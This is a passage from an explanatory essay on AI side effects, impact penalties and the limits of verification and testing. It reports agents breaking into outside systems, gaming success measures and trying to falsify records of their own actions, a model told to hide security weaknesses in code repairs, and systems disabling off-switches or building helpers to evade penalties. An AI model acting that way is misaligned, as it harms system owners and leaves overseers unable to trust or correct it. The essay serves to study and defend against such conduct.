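These break-ins were a means to the agents' goals, unlike the comment on the support ticket. The agents entered other people's systems because they expected to find something useful there. In the Hugging Face case, they were also trying to game the measure of success. Some of the harm was still a by-product, since Mythos 5 had meant its software for a computer in the exercise, not for the 15 outside machines. The emptied file falls between a means and a by-product. The script emptied it to avoid repeating itself, but a slightly different script would have left the file alone.

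The distinction affects the remedy. An agent loses little by avoiding a by-product, so pointing out the damage may be enough, as it often was for Bob. An agent that needs to get into a system to finish its task has reason to look for a way around whatever blocks it. Mythos 5 briefly searched for money to pay for something its plan required, a small example of the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted. Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they thought the scoring system would check them.

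### Older and newer models

A few of these studies tested older and newer models in the same way. In each comparison, the newer model caused harm less often:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| VeriHarm-Bench: task completed with harm | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.0% | Claude Opus 5: 56.2% |
| VeriHarm-Bench: task completed with harm | GPT-5.5-Pro: 53.7% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 50.7% |
| Jones and colleagues, most severe operating-system prompts | Claude 4.5 Opus: 93% | Claude 4.6 Opus: 80% |
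| Jones and colleagues, most severe multi-application prompts | Claude 4.5 Opus: 90% | Claude 4.6 Opus: 70% |
| Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident: severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

Some of these improvements are more reliable than others. The 16-point difference between the two Claude models on VeriHarm-Bench is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3-point difference between the GPT models could easily be. The figures from Jones and colleagues come from an automatic evaluator and only 30 prompts of each type. When people checked the results for Claude 4.5 Opus, they confirmed harm on 57% of the operating-system prompts, compared with the evaluator's 93%.

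Anthropic's comparison shows the largest improvement but is the hardest to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better on a real network, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too.

Mythos 5 is an exception to the trend towards safer models, as its lower alignment rating suggested. The earlier Opus 4.7 dropped many of its attacks when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised them, but Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little when given hints that its targets were real. A good result on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement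 between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 means they are identical.

Changes in training may again explain part of the improvement, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced its biased reasoning.

### From small harms to large ones

The benchmarks show that an agent can do what its user asked and still damage something the request didn't mention, without hostility or any plan to gain power. They are much weaker evidence that damage grows as optimisation becomes more powerful. To test that directly, researchers would have to keep the objective fixed, vary how hard the agent optimised it, and measure the damage at each level.

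One of Choudhury and colleagues' experiments comes fairly close. They reduced the number of turns Bob could take on each task from 15 to 8, and the share of tasks with a favour fell from 86% to 43%. The proportion of favours that caused harm stayed about the same, so the number of harmful favours fell by roughly half. With only 4 turns, Bob did no favours. The agent did more harm when it had more turns, but only because it did more favours. The experiment showed nothing like the sudden collapse in the three-goods example.

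The benchmarks also cannot measure how often disasters would happen. If a disaster occurred on one task in 10,000, there would be an 80% chance of seeing none in 2,211 runs. Even a reckless agent can do only minor damage in a simulated office, because it contains nothing that would be disastrous to lose.

The security incidents give some idea of what happens when such an agent has wider access. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults in earlier tests. It regards the incidents as more severe cases of known problems, but admits that nothing in its pre-release tests indicated misalignment this serious. The incidents were still far from the catastrophes discussed earlier, because Anthropic's models kept to their exercises and none of the agents was competing with people for land or energy.

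The size of the damage matters, and so does whether people can undo it. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) distinguish reversible changes, such as moving a meeting, from irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending an email or paying for something. They trained small models to ask before taking an irreversible step. The models learned to do this with the office tools used in training, but the habit carried over only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. Good behaviour on small, familiar tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it could cause harm in a new way.

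## Defining low impact in mathematics

Impact measures penalise large changes of any kind, so that designers don't have to list every possible harm. Each one needs a baseline, the state of the world with which the designer compares the actual one, and a way of measuring the distance between the two. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as separate choices and subtract the distance from the task reward:

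total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The weight β determines how much impact matters. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalising irreversible changes to banning them, because some tasks require such changes. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs. With the right weight, the penalty exceeds what a robot gains by breaking a vase to carry a box across a room one second faster, but doesn't exceed the large reward for making an omelette.

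The baseline need not be a good state of the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance. For example, if a house would burn down while a robot stood still, the baseline can include the burnt house, and the fire doesn't count as the robot's doing.

### Three baselines

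The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system started. It works badly when people or natural processes also change things. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Eating the dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the robot took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. It could have reached its own goal just as quickly without touching the food.

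A second option is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the system had never acted. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use the world in which nobody succeeded in switching the system on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

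But this baseline can reward a system for undoing its own good results. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and a robot earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline world the vase soon breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the robot loses 2 points for each step the vase stays intact and 15 steps remain, it finishes with 20 points by leaving the vase safe. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after 3 steps, it finishes with 44. Similarly, every patient who survived because of a medical system's treatment would count as a continuing deviation.

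The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual result with what would have happened if the system had skipped only its latest action. The robot loses 2 points once, when it rescues the vase, and finishes with 48. On the next step the vase is already safe, so standing still brings no further penalty.

| Baseline | The world used for comparison | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
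|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was at the start | Robot takes the diner's food | Robot rescues the vase |
| Inaction | If the system had never acted | Robot leaves the food alone | Robot rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | If the system had skipped its latest action | Robot leaves the food alone | Robot rescues the vase |

A baseline that skips only the latest action can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, skipping the latest action would not prevent the break, so the robot receives no penalty. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results. This penalises the robot for the broken vase when it lets go, but it requires a good model of the world.

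Even this repair misses some harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the robot has no further reason to prevent it.

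Undoing an earlier action is therefore bad for the rescued vase but good for the door. The 2020 paper attributes the difference to the purpose of each task, since saving the vase was the goal of the first task, while opening the door was only a means to the goal of the second. It recommends using the full inaction baseline with a reward that depends on the state of the vase, not on lifting it. In the belt example, a reward of 3 points for every step with an intact vase would outweigh the penalty of 2.

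Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it stops steering, so a car that compared its actions with doing nothing would not be penalised for spilling coffee over its passengers. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but it applies only to driving. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, consider a compromise in which the system chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with inaction from the start of that period. A robot that opened a door during the period would then have a reason to close it on its way out, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago, to which people have since adapted. The system would still not be penalised for harm that appears after the period ends.

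### Relative reachability

Once the designer has a baseline, the obvious way to measure distance is to ask how hard it would be to get back to it. In the 2018 paper, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number no greater than 1. When γ is exactly 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting to y. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline), which reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible. A robot that has to break one egg can then burn down the kitchen at no extra cost.

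Relative reachability considers every state the robot could have reached from the baseline and measures how much of that access it has lost:

distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, and a robot can break them but not mend them. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them from the state in which every vase is intact.

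| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The penalty now rises with the damage, but by less and less. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first ten would bring the penalty to 0.999, and breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. This happens because the formula gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

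In their experiments, relative reachability led a robot to push a box along a wall instead of into a corner, while the unreachability penalty failed with all three baselines. However, they tried eight values of the weight β for each method and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safety and success that the robot couldn't see, and a designer in the real world has no such measure. The experiments show that a good weight existed in these small worlds, but not how to find one elsewhere. The exact calculation is also impractical in larger worlds because it involves every pair of states.

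### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what a system could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the system some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The system doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue them:

penalty(a) = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

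scale = sum over goals i of Qᵢ(nothing)

AUP reward(a) = task reward(a) − λ × penalty(a) ÷ scale

Here Qᵢ(a) is the most the system could earn on goal i if it took action a now and then worked only on that goal. The weight λ has the same role as β.

Suppose the robot with the box has two auxiliary goals, stacking chairs and arranging flowers in the vase. If it does nothing now, they are worth 10 and 6, so the scale is 16. Breaking the vase leaves the first goal at 10 but reduces the second to 0. Walking round reduces both slightly, to 9.5 and 5.8, because the robot ends up further from the chairs and the flowers. With λ = 1, the results are:

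| Action | Task reward | Goal values afterwards | Penalty ÷ scale | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 10 and 0 | (0 + 6) ÷ 16 = 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Walk round it | 0.9 | 9.5 and 5.8 | (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 16 = 0.044 | 0.856 |

The robot chooses the careful route, as it would at any weight between about 0.30 and 20.6. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the robot does nothing.

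The robot spared the vase without being told that vases are valuable, but only because it had a goal that involved the vase. If breaking it had affected neither goal, the robot would have broken it for a reward of 1. Turner and colleagues found that they didn't need to choose the goals carefully. In a small world where the robot could push a crate into a corner, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop it from doing so. Their explanation is that different goals often depend on the same things, so a system that preserves its ability to pursue many of them will probably preserve its ability to do what people want.

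AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty for losses alone would give it no reason to leave its off-switch working. But comparing disabling the switch with a single step of inaction understates the effect. With the paper's discount rate of 0.996 per step, staying switched on for ever is worth 250 under an auxiliary goal that rewards it. If the robot waits one step before disabling the switch, the value falls to 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, even though doing so determines whether the robot stays on or is shut down. The researchers corrected this by simulating several steps of inaction.

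With that correction, AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. Relative reachability failed two, because the robot disabled its off-switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would have passed with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the effects of those two choices than about which method is better.

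### Future tasks

The future-tasks method starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the system to do something else later in the same surroundings. While the system works on its current task, it earns a bonus for remaining able to complete possible later ones:

bonus = β × D × sum over tasks i of F(i) × average of γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Nᵢ is the number of steps task i would take from the actual state, and N′ᵢ is the number from the baseline state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

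Using the larger of the two numbers prevents interference. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task involving the vase would take 5 steps from either state. The task's term is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and it falls to zero if the robot breaks the vase. Moving closer, so that the task would take only 2 steps from the robot's current state, does not increase the term. In the sushi restaurant, the diner eats the dish in the baseline world, so no task involving the dish is possible there. The term for any such task is zero whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by taking the dish.

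Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance events, a system that receives only this bonus cannot do better than to follow the baseline. In such worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main contribution is a clearer justification. Chance events are harder to handle. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days, the robot should leave the visitor alone on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others. To do this, it would have to know which kind of day it was, and the researchers don't know how to arrange that outside a simulation.

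An exact version of the method caused neither interference nor side effects in four small worlds, but it ran out of memory on a fifth, a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the bonus could handle this puzzle but left about one box stuck per attempt, while a robot with no bonus left all three stuck.

### The SafeLife experiments

All these tests used small worlds that researchers had designed by hand. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward. These are fragile, and a single careless step can start a chain reaction that destroys a whole pattern. When the agent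 has finished, the side-effect score compares the remaining green cells with those that would have been there without the agent.

The damage caused by agents trained only for reward fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their tasks. The agents then kept improving at the tasks without becoming any safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for changing any cell from its starting state. In levels with "spawners", which create new living cells at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners, much as the robot removed the sushi.

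In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. They trained a neural network on 100,000 frames of random play to summarise the game screen as one number, and the agent's single auxiliary goal was to make that number large. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

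| Task | Side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |

The best results show that avoiding side effects need not make a learning agent worse at its task. In two of the levels without spawners, penalising any change from the starting state protected green cells better than AUP did, but earned less reward. Near spawners, that penalty usually left the agent wandering about and earning nothing.

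Other results are harder to explain. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the earlier small worlds, but in SafeLife AUP did poorly with more than two. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving altogether. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. AUP doesn't prevent serious mistakes while an agent is still learning. SafeLife was an advance on a room with one crate, but it still measured only one kind of damage on a small grid.

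### A limit on the rate of violations

AUP leaves the designer to choose λ and doesn't limit how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted it in May 2026 to provide such a limit. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score a proposed action, including smaller language models. The system chooses the action a with the highest value of

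usefulness(a) − λ × sum over overseers i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline action)|

where qᵢ is an overseer's score. After each action, someone records a loss between 0 and 1, and the weight changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The user chooses the target rate α, and η is the size of each adjustment. A violation makes the system more cautious, and harmless actions gradually make it less so. Over T actions, the average loss satisfies

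average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight so high that the system always prefers the baseline action. The proof is short. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ cannot rise again until it has dropped back below λ̄. It therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η. Since every violation pushes λ up, a ceiling on λ is also a ceiling on the number of violations.

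Suppose the target is 5%, η is 0.1, λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 0.8. The bound is then 14% after 100 actions, 5.9% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000.

The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces, but it needs several other assumptions:

- The system always has a baseline action available, and that action never causes a loss.
- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
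- The overseers, taken together, score every other action differently from the baseline action.
- The starting weight is no higher than λ̄ + η.
- Someone observes the exact loss immediately after each action.

Overman and Bayati relax the last assumption. Random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks as T grows, and a delay of up to D steps adds D ÷ T. The third assumption depends on the overseers' abilities. If none of them can distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, no weight will prevent it. If they can barely tell them apart, λ̄ becomes very large and the bound loose.

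In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each of 300 software faults. The researchers secretly told it to hide a security weakness in about half of its most thorough repairs. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair in ten calls. The quickest attempt served as the baseline.

| Method | Sabotaged repairs accepted | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
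| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a 5% target it recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between the baseline and the unrestricted agent. In a second experiment, on text-based adventure games with ethical choices, an agent with a 15% target committed violations 12.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent, but earned about the same reward.

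The software experiment was designed to satisfy the hardest assumptions. The researchers knew which repairs contained weaknesses, and the baseline repairs never did. In practice, a hidden weakness might go unnoticed for years. The bound also covers only harms that someone has defined as losses, whereas AUP was meant to work without a definition of harm. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An average of 1% permits one disaster in 100 actions, and raising λ afterwards doesn't undo the disaster.

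### Small causes and delayed effects

Every action has effects that can grow over time. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result, and changes who wins. Under a measure that counted every consequence, making breakfast would have an enormous impact.

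Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only predictable effects should count. Before breakfast, nobody could say which candidate the apricots would help, so each candidate's chances were the same with or without the system. They propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. The system would have to keep its predictions for these facts close to what they would be if it had never been switched on. Nobody needs to measure the facts. Their purpose is to be so numerous and varied that a system couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. One suggested penalty is

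R = the largest value, over all complete descriptions v, of |P(v if on) − P(v if off)|

This version can miss large changes because it uses only the largest difference in probability. Suppose the description is a list of 20 fair coin tosses, so each of the roughly one million possible lists has a probability of about one in a million. If a system rigs the first ten tosses to come up heads, each list that remains possible has a probability of about one in a thousand. R is then only about 0.001, although the system has made certain something that previously had a probability of one in 1,024. Adding up the differences over all the lists would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example, and they also consider measuring how much information about the future an observer would need to work out that the system had ever existed.

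A penalty that counts only predictable effects ignores any harm the system fails to predict. The people who shipped cargo to Guam didn't expect to bring a snake that would eliminate its forest birds, so such a penalty would not have stopped them. Naiff and Goel add that because the system makes the predictions itself, it would have an incentive to alter its model of the world so that it predicted little impact from its plans.

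### Many systems with small impacts

Many individually minor actions can also add up to harm. Suppose 1,000 automated pumps each lower a lake by one millimetre. Measured against a world in which it alone is switched off, each pump has an impact of one millimetre, but together they lower the lake by a metre.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no similar problem remains. Indifference would discourage a system from relying on others to complete a harmful plan. It seems less useful for the lake, since the pumps can drain it without considering each other. A baseline in which none of the pumps ran would show the full metre, but someone would then have to decide how to divide the penalty.

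A single system can exploit the same gap by building a second one. AUP limits changes in the system's own abilities, so the system could create a helper, give up control of it and let it acquire power that the system would be penalised for acquiring itself. Naiff and Goel report that measures which penalise gains in ability have this loophole, while those that penalise only losses do not. However, under a measure that penalises only losses, a sufficiently powerful system could transform the world and incur little penalty, because it could still reach nearly every state it could reach before. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts avoids the helper loophole, since a change in a listed fact, such as air pressure, counts whichever system caused it.

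### How the world is represented

A penalty for change also depends on how the designer describes the world. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI system calculates that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the system measures impact by mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison. Choosing a better description requires some idea of what people care about, and impact measures were supposed to remove the need for that.

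Impact should arguably be easier to learn than values, because people who disagree about whether a war is justified can still agree that it is a large change. If people disagree about the size of a change, the system can use the larger estimate. Overestimating an impact makes the system less useful but not more dangerous. Rough indicators of impact are also often good enough. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

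Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on human judgements of impact, but warn that a system might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The impact model would then be another proxy objective, and strong optimisation against it could cause the same problems as any other.

### Useful tasks that change a great deal

Some of the most valuable tasks require large impacts. Eradicating Guinea worm, for example, permanently changes the lives of everyone who would have caught it. A strict impact penalty would stop a system from eradicating the disease, and a penalty weak enough to allow it might also allow many other large impacts.

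Designers could start with a very high weight on the penalty and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein object that the system might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose a careful way of ending a disease has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5, mostly for its intended effect on people's lives. A reckless way that skips some safety trials has a penalty of 5.3 and, because it is faster, a reward of 1.1.

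| Weight | Do nothing | Careful cure | Reckless cure | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 | Do nothing |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Reckless cure |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | Reckless cure |

No weight leads the system to choose the careful cure. As the weight falls, the system first adopts the plan with the most reward per unit of penalty. Walking round the vase earned about 20.6 per unit, against 2.7 for breaking it, so gradually lowering the weight would have been safe. The careful cure earns 0.200 per unit and the reckless one 0.208, so the system adopts the reckless cure first. The two ratios are close because the large penalty the cures share outweighs the difference between them.

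Exempting the intended effect from the penalty would help, since designers often know exactly what benefit they want. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, the system may only send a message, and the penalty ignores the message's contents. This closes off other routes of influence but doesn't make the advice in the message safe.

A more careful version compares worlds in which the task succeeds. Suppose a system recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random program would choose one if the system were off. A year later, people announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The system has to keep the world in which its recommendation succeeded similar to the world in which a random choice succeeded. It can raise the chance of success from one in 1,000 to near certainty, but it may not change anything else. This approach works only if success is reasonably possible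 without the system, so it would help little in finding a cure that people would almost never find by luck. Quantilizers have much the same limitation.

Armstrong and Levinstein's last suggestion divides a large task between two systems. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, for example, one system calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off, where the laser would miss and its own answer would have almost no effect. Both therefore give correct answers, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either system can detect that the other is running, so it is unsuitable for work such as a vaccination campaign, where two systems would soon come across each other.

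## What a guarantee could cover, and what it could not

An impact penalty can discourage side effects, but people may want firmer assurance before they switch on a powerful system. A guarantee is a proof or a statistical bound showing that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. It can cover the program, the system's aims, or what happens in the world:

| Guarantee about | Deep Blue | Robot with the box |
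|---|---|---|
| The program | It never makes an illegal move | Its control software never crashes |
| The aims | It searches for winning positions | It looks for routes that it expects to break nothing |
| The world | It beats Kasparov | Nothing breaks |

Only a guarantee about the world would directly rule out harmful side effects.

### Programs, aims and outcomes

Engineers already prove that programs have certain properties. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the Perseverance rover's lander to fail during its descent to Mars in 2021. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that this guarantee didn't cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis cited in the essay attributes roughly 20% of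 the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

The chess computer Deep Blue shows the difference between aims and outcomes. It lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, after its makers improved it. In both years, an inspector could have learned from its code that it searched for winning positions, but not how Kasparov would reply.

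Yudkowsky and colleagues think guarantees about aims may be achievable because a computer chip, unlike the world outside it, is an almost perfectly deterministic environment. They are less worried about having no guarantee about outcomes, since an agent whose plan fails can correct its beliefs about the world and try again. That works after a lost chess game, but a robot that has broken a vase can't undo the damage by choosing a better route next time.

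Deep Blue was unusually easy to inspect because people had written its scoring rules. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and its aim is not written anywhere in its code. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, argues that even a small model is far too large for current verification tools to handle usefully.

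### What clean tests can establish

Testing avoids the need to understand a system's insides. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

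| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but a clean record of that length can't show it.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is only probable because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 million miles without an intervention.

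The bound also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the old record would then be a poor guide to future safety. Suppose a system passes all 3,000 trials, but 1% of its real uses are of a kind that testing never covered, and it fails on half of those. Its failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the upper bound of 0.1%.

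Testing is less reliable when people want a system to fail, because they search for its weaknesses instead of sampling situations at random. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that use will differ from testing. Overman and Bayati's limit on violations can hold despite that difference, but only if someone observes the harm after each action.

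Engineers can get stronger bounds by combining safeguards. If two independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, only one in a million will get past both. But if the second check misses a tenth of the actions that the first misses, the figure rises to one in 10,000. Two AI monitors trained on similar data could easily miss the same actions.

### Why no method can judge every program

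Reading a program might reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, but this approach has a basic limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

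Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a checker can always decide whether a program has the property. Assume that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks it. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose some program G that has the property.
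3. For any program M and input w, write a new program that silently runs M on w and, if M stops, behaves exactly like G.
4. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M never stops, neither does the new program, and it lacks the property.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops, which Turing proved that no method can always do.

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, not its text. A checker can easily decide whether a program contains a delete command, but it can't always decide whether the program will ever run it.

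*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to dangerous AI. It replaces G with a routine that harms people, so the program runs M and then causes harm if M stops. A method that could recognise every harmful program would again solve the halting problem. The paper concludes that no algorithm can reliably block harmful programs while allowing all others. The same argument applies to any definition of a harmful side effect.

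*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is clearly harmless. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER's researchers therefore disagreed with the many press reports that took the theorem to mean nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

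Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent system could help with problems like epidemics and poverty only if it could run any program. CSER replies that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary either.

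CSER is right about what the theorem proves. The restriction could still make coding agents less useful, since part of their value today is that they can write and run almost any program. One compromise is to let an agent write any program but run only those that a checker approves.

### Rules that a finite record cannot settle

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies such a checker, called a gatekeeper. It examines programs written by an AI assistant, and must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

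| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps (and a fixed number of requests) | Yes | Yes |

If a program will eventually take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, running it for long enough will reveal this. But if the safe stays shut for a thousand steps, it might still open on the next one.

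Suppose a program examines the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program will leave the safe shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test. A gatekeeper could certify the program only by proving the conjecture.

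Better rules can't remove the problem entirely. For any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper also never approves. This program searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. Accepting such evidence would therefore mean approving an unsafe program, which the gatekeeper never does, so the program searches forever without doing harm. It is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

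"Cause no harmful side effects" is also a rule about what must never happen, so no period of good behaviour can prove that a program will always comply, although one broken vase is enough to prove a violation. Violations of this rule are harder to confirm than violations of a rule about a safe, because harm is not a single, clearly defined operation and may take decades to appear, as it did in Guam.

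These results still leave designers several options:

- **Limit the running time.** A gatekeeper can run a program in isolation for the permitted time and see what it does. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program.
- **Reject whatever can't be verified.** The Linux operating system's eBPF verifier admits only those extensions that it can prove safe, so it turns away some harmless ones.
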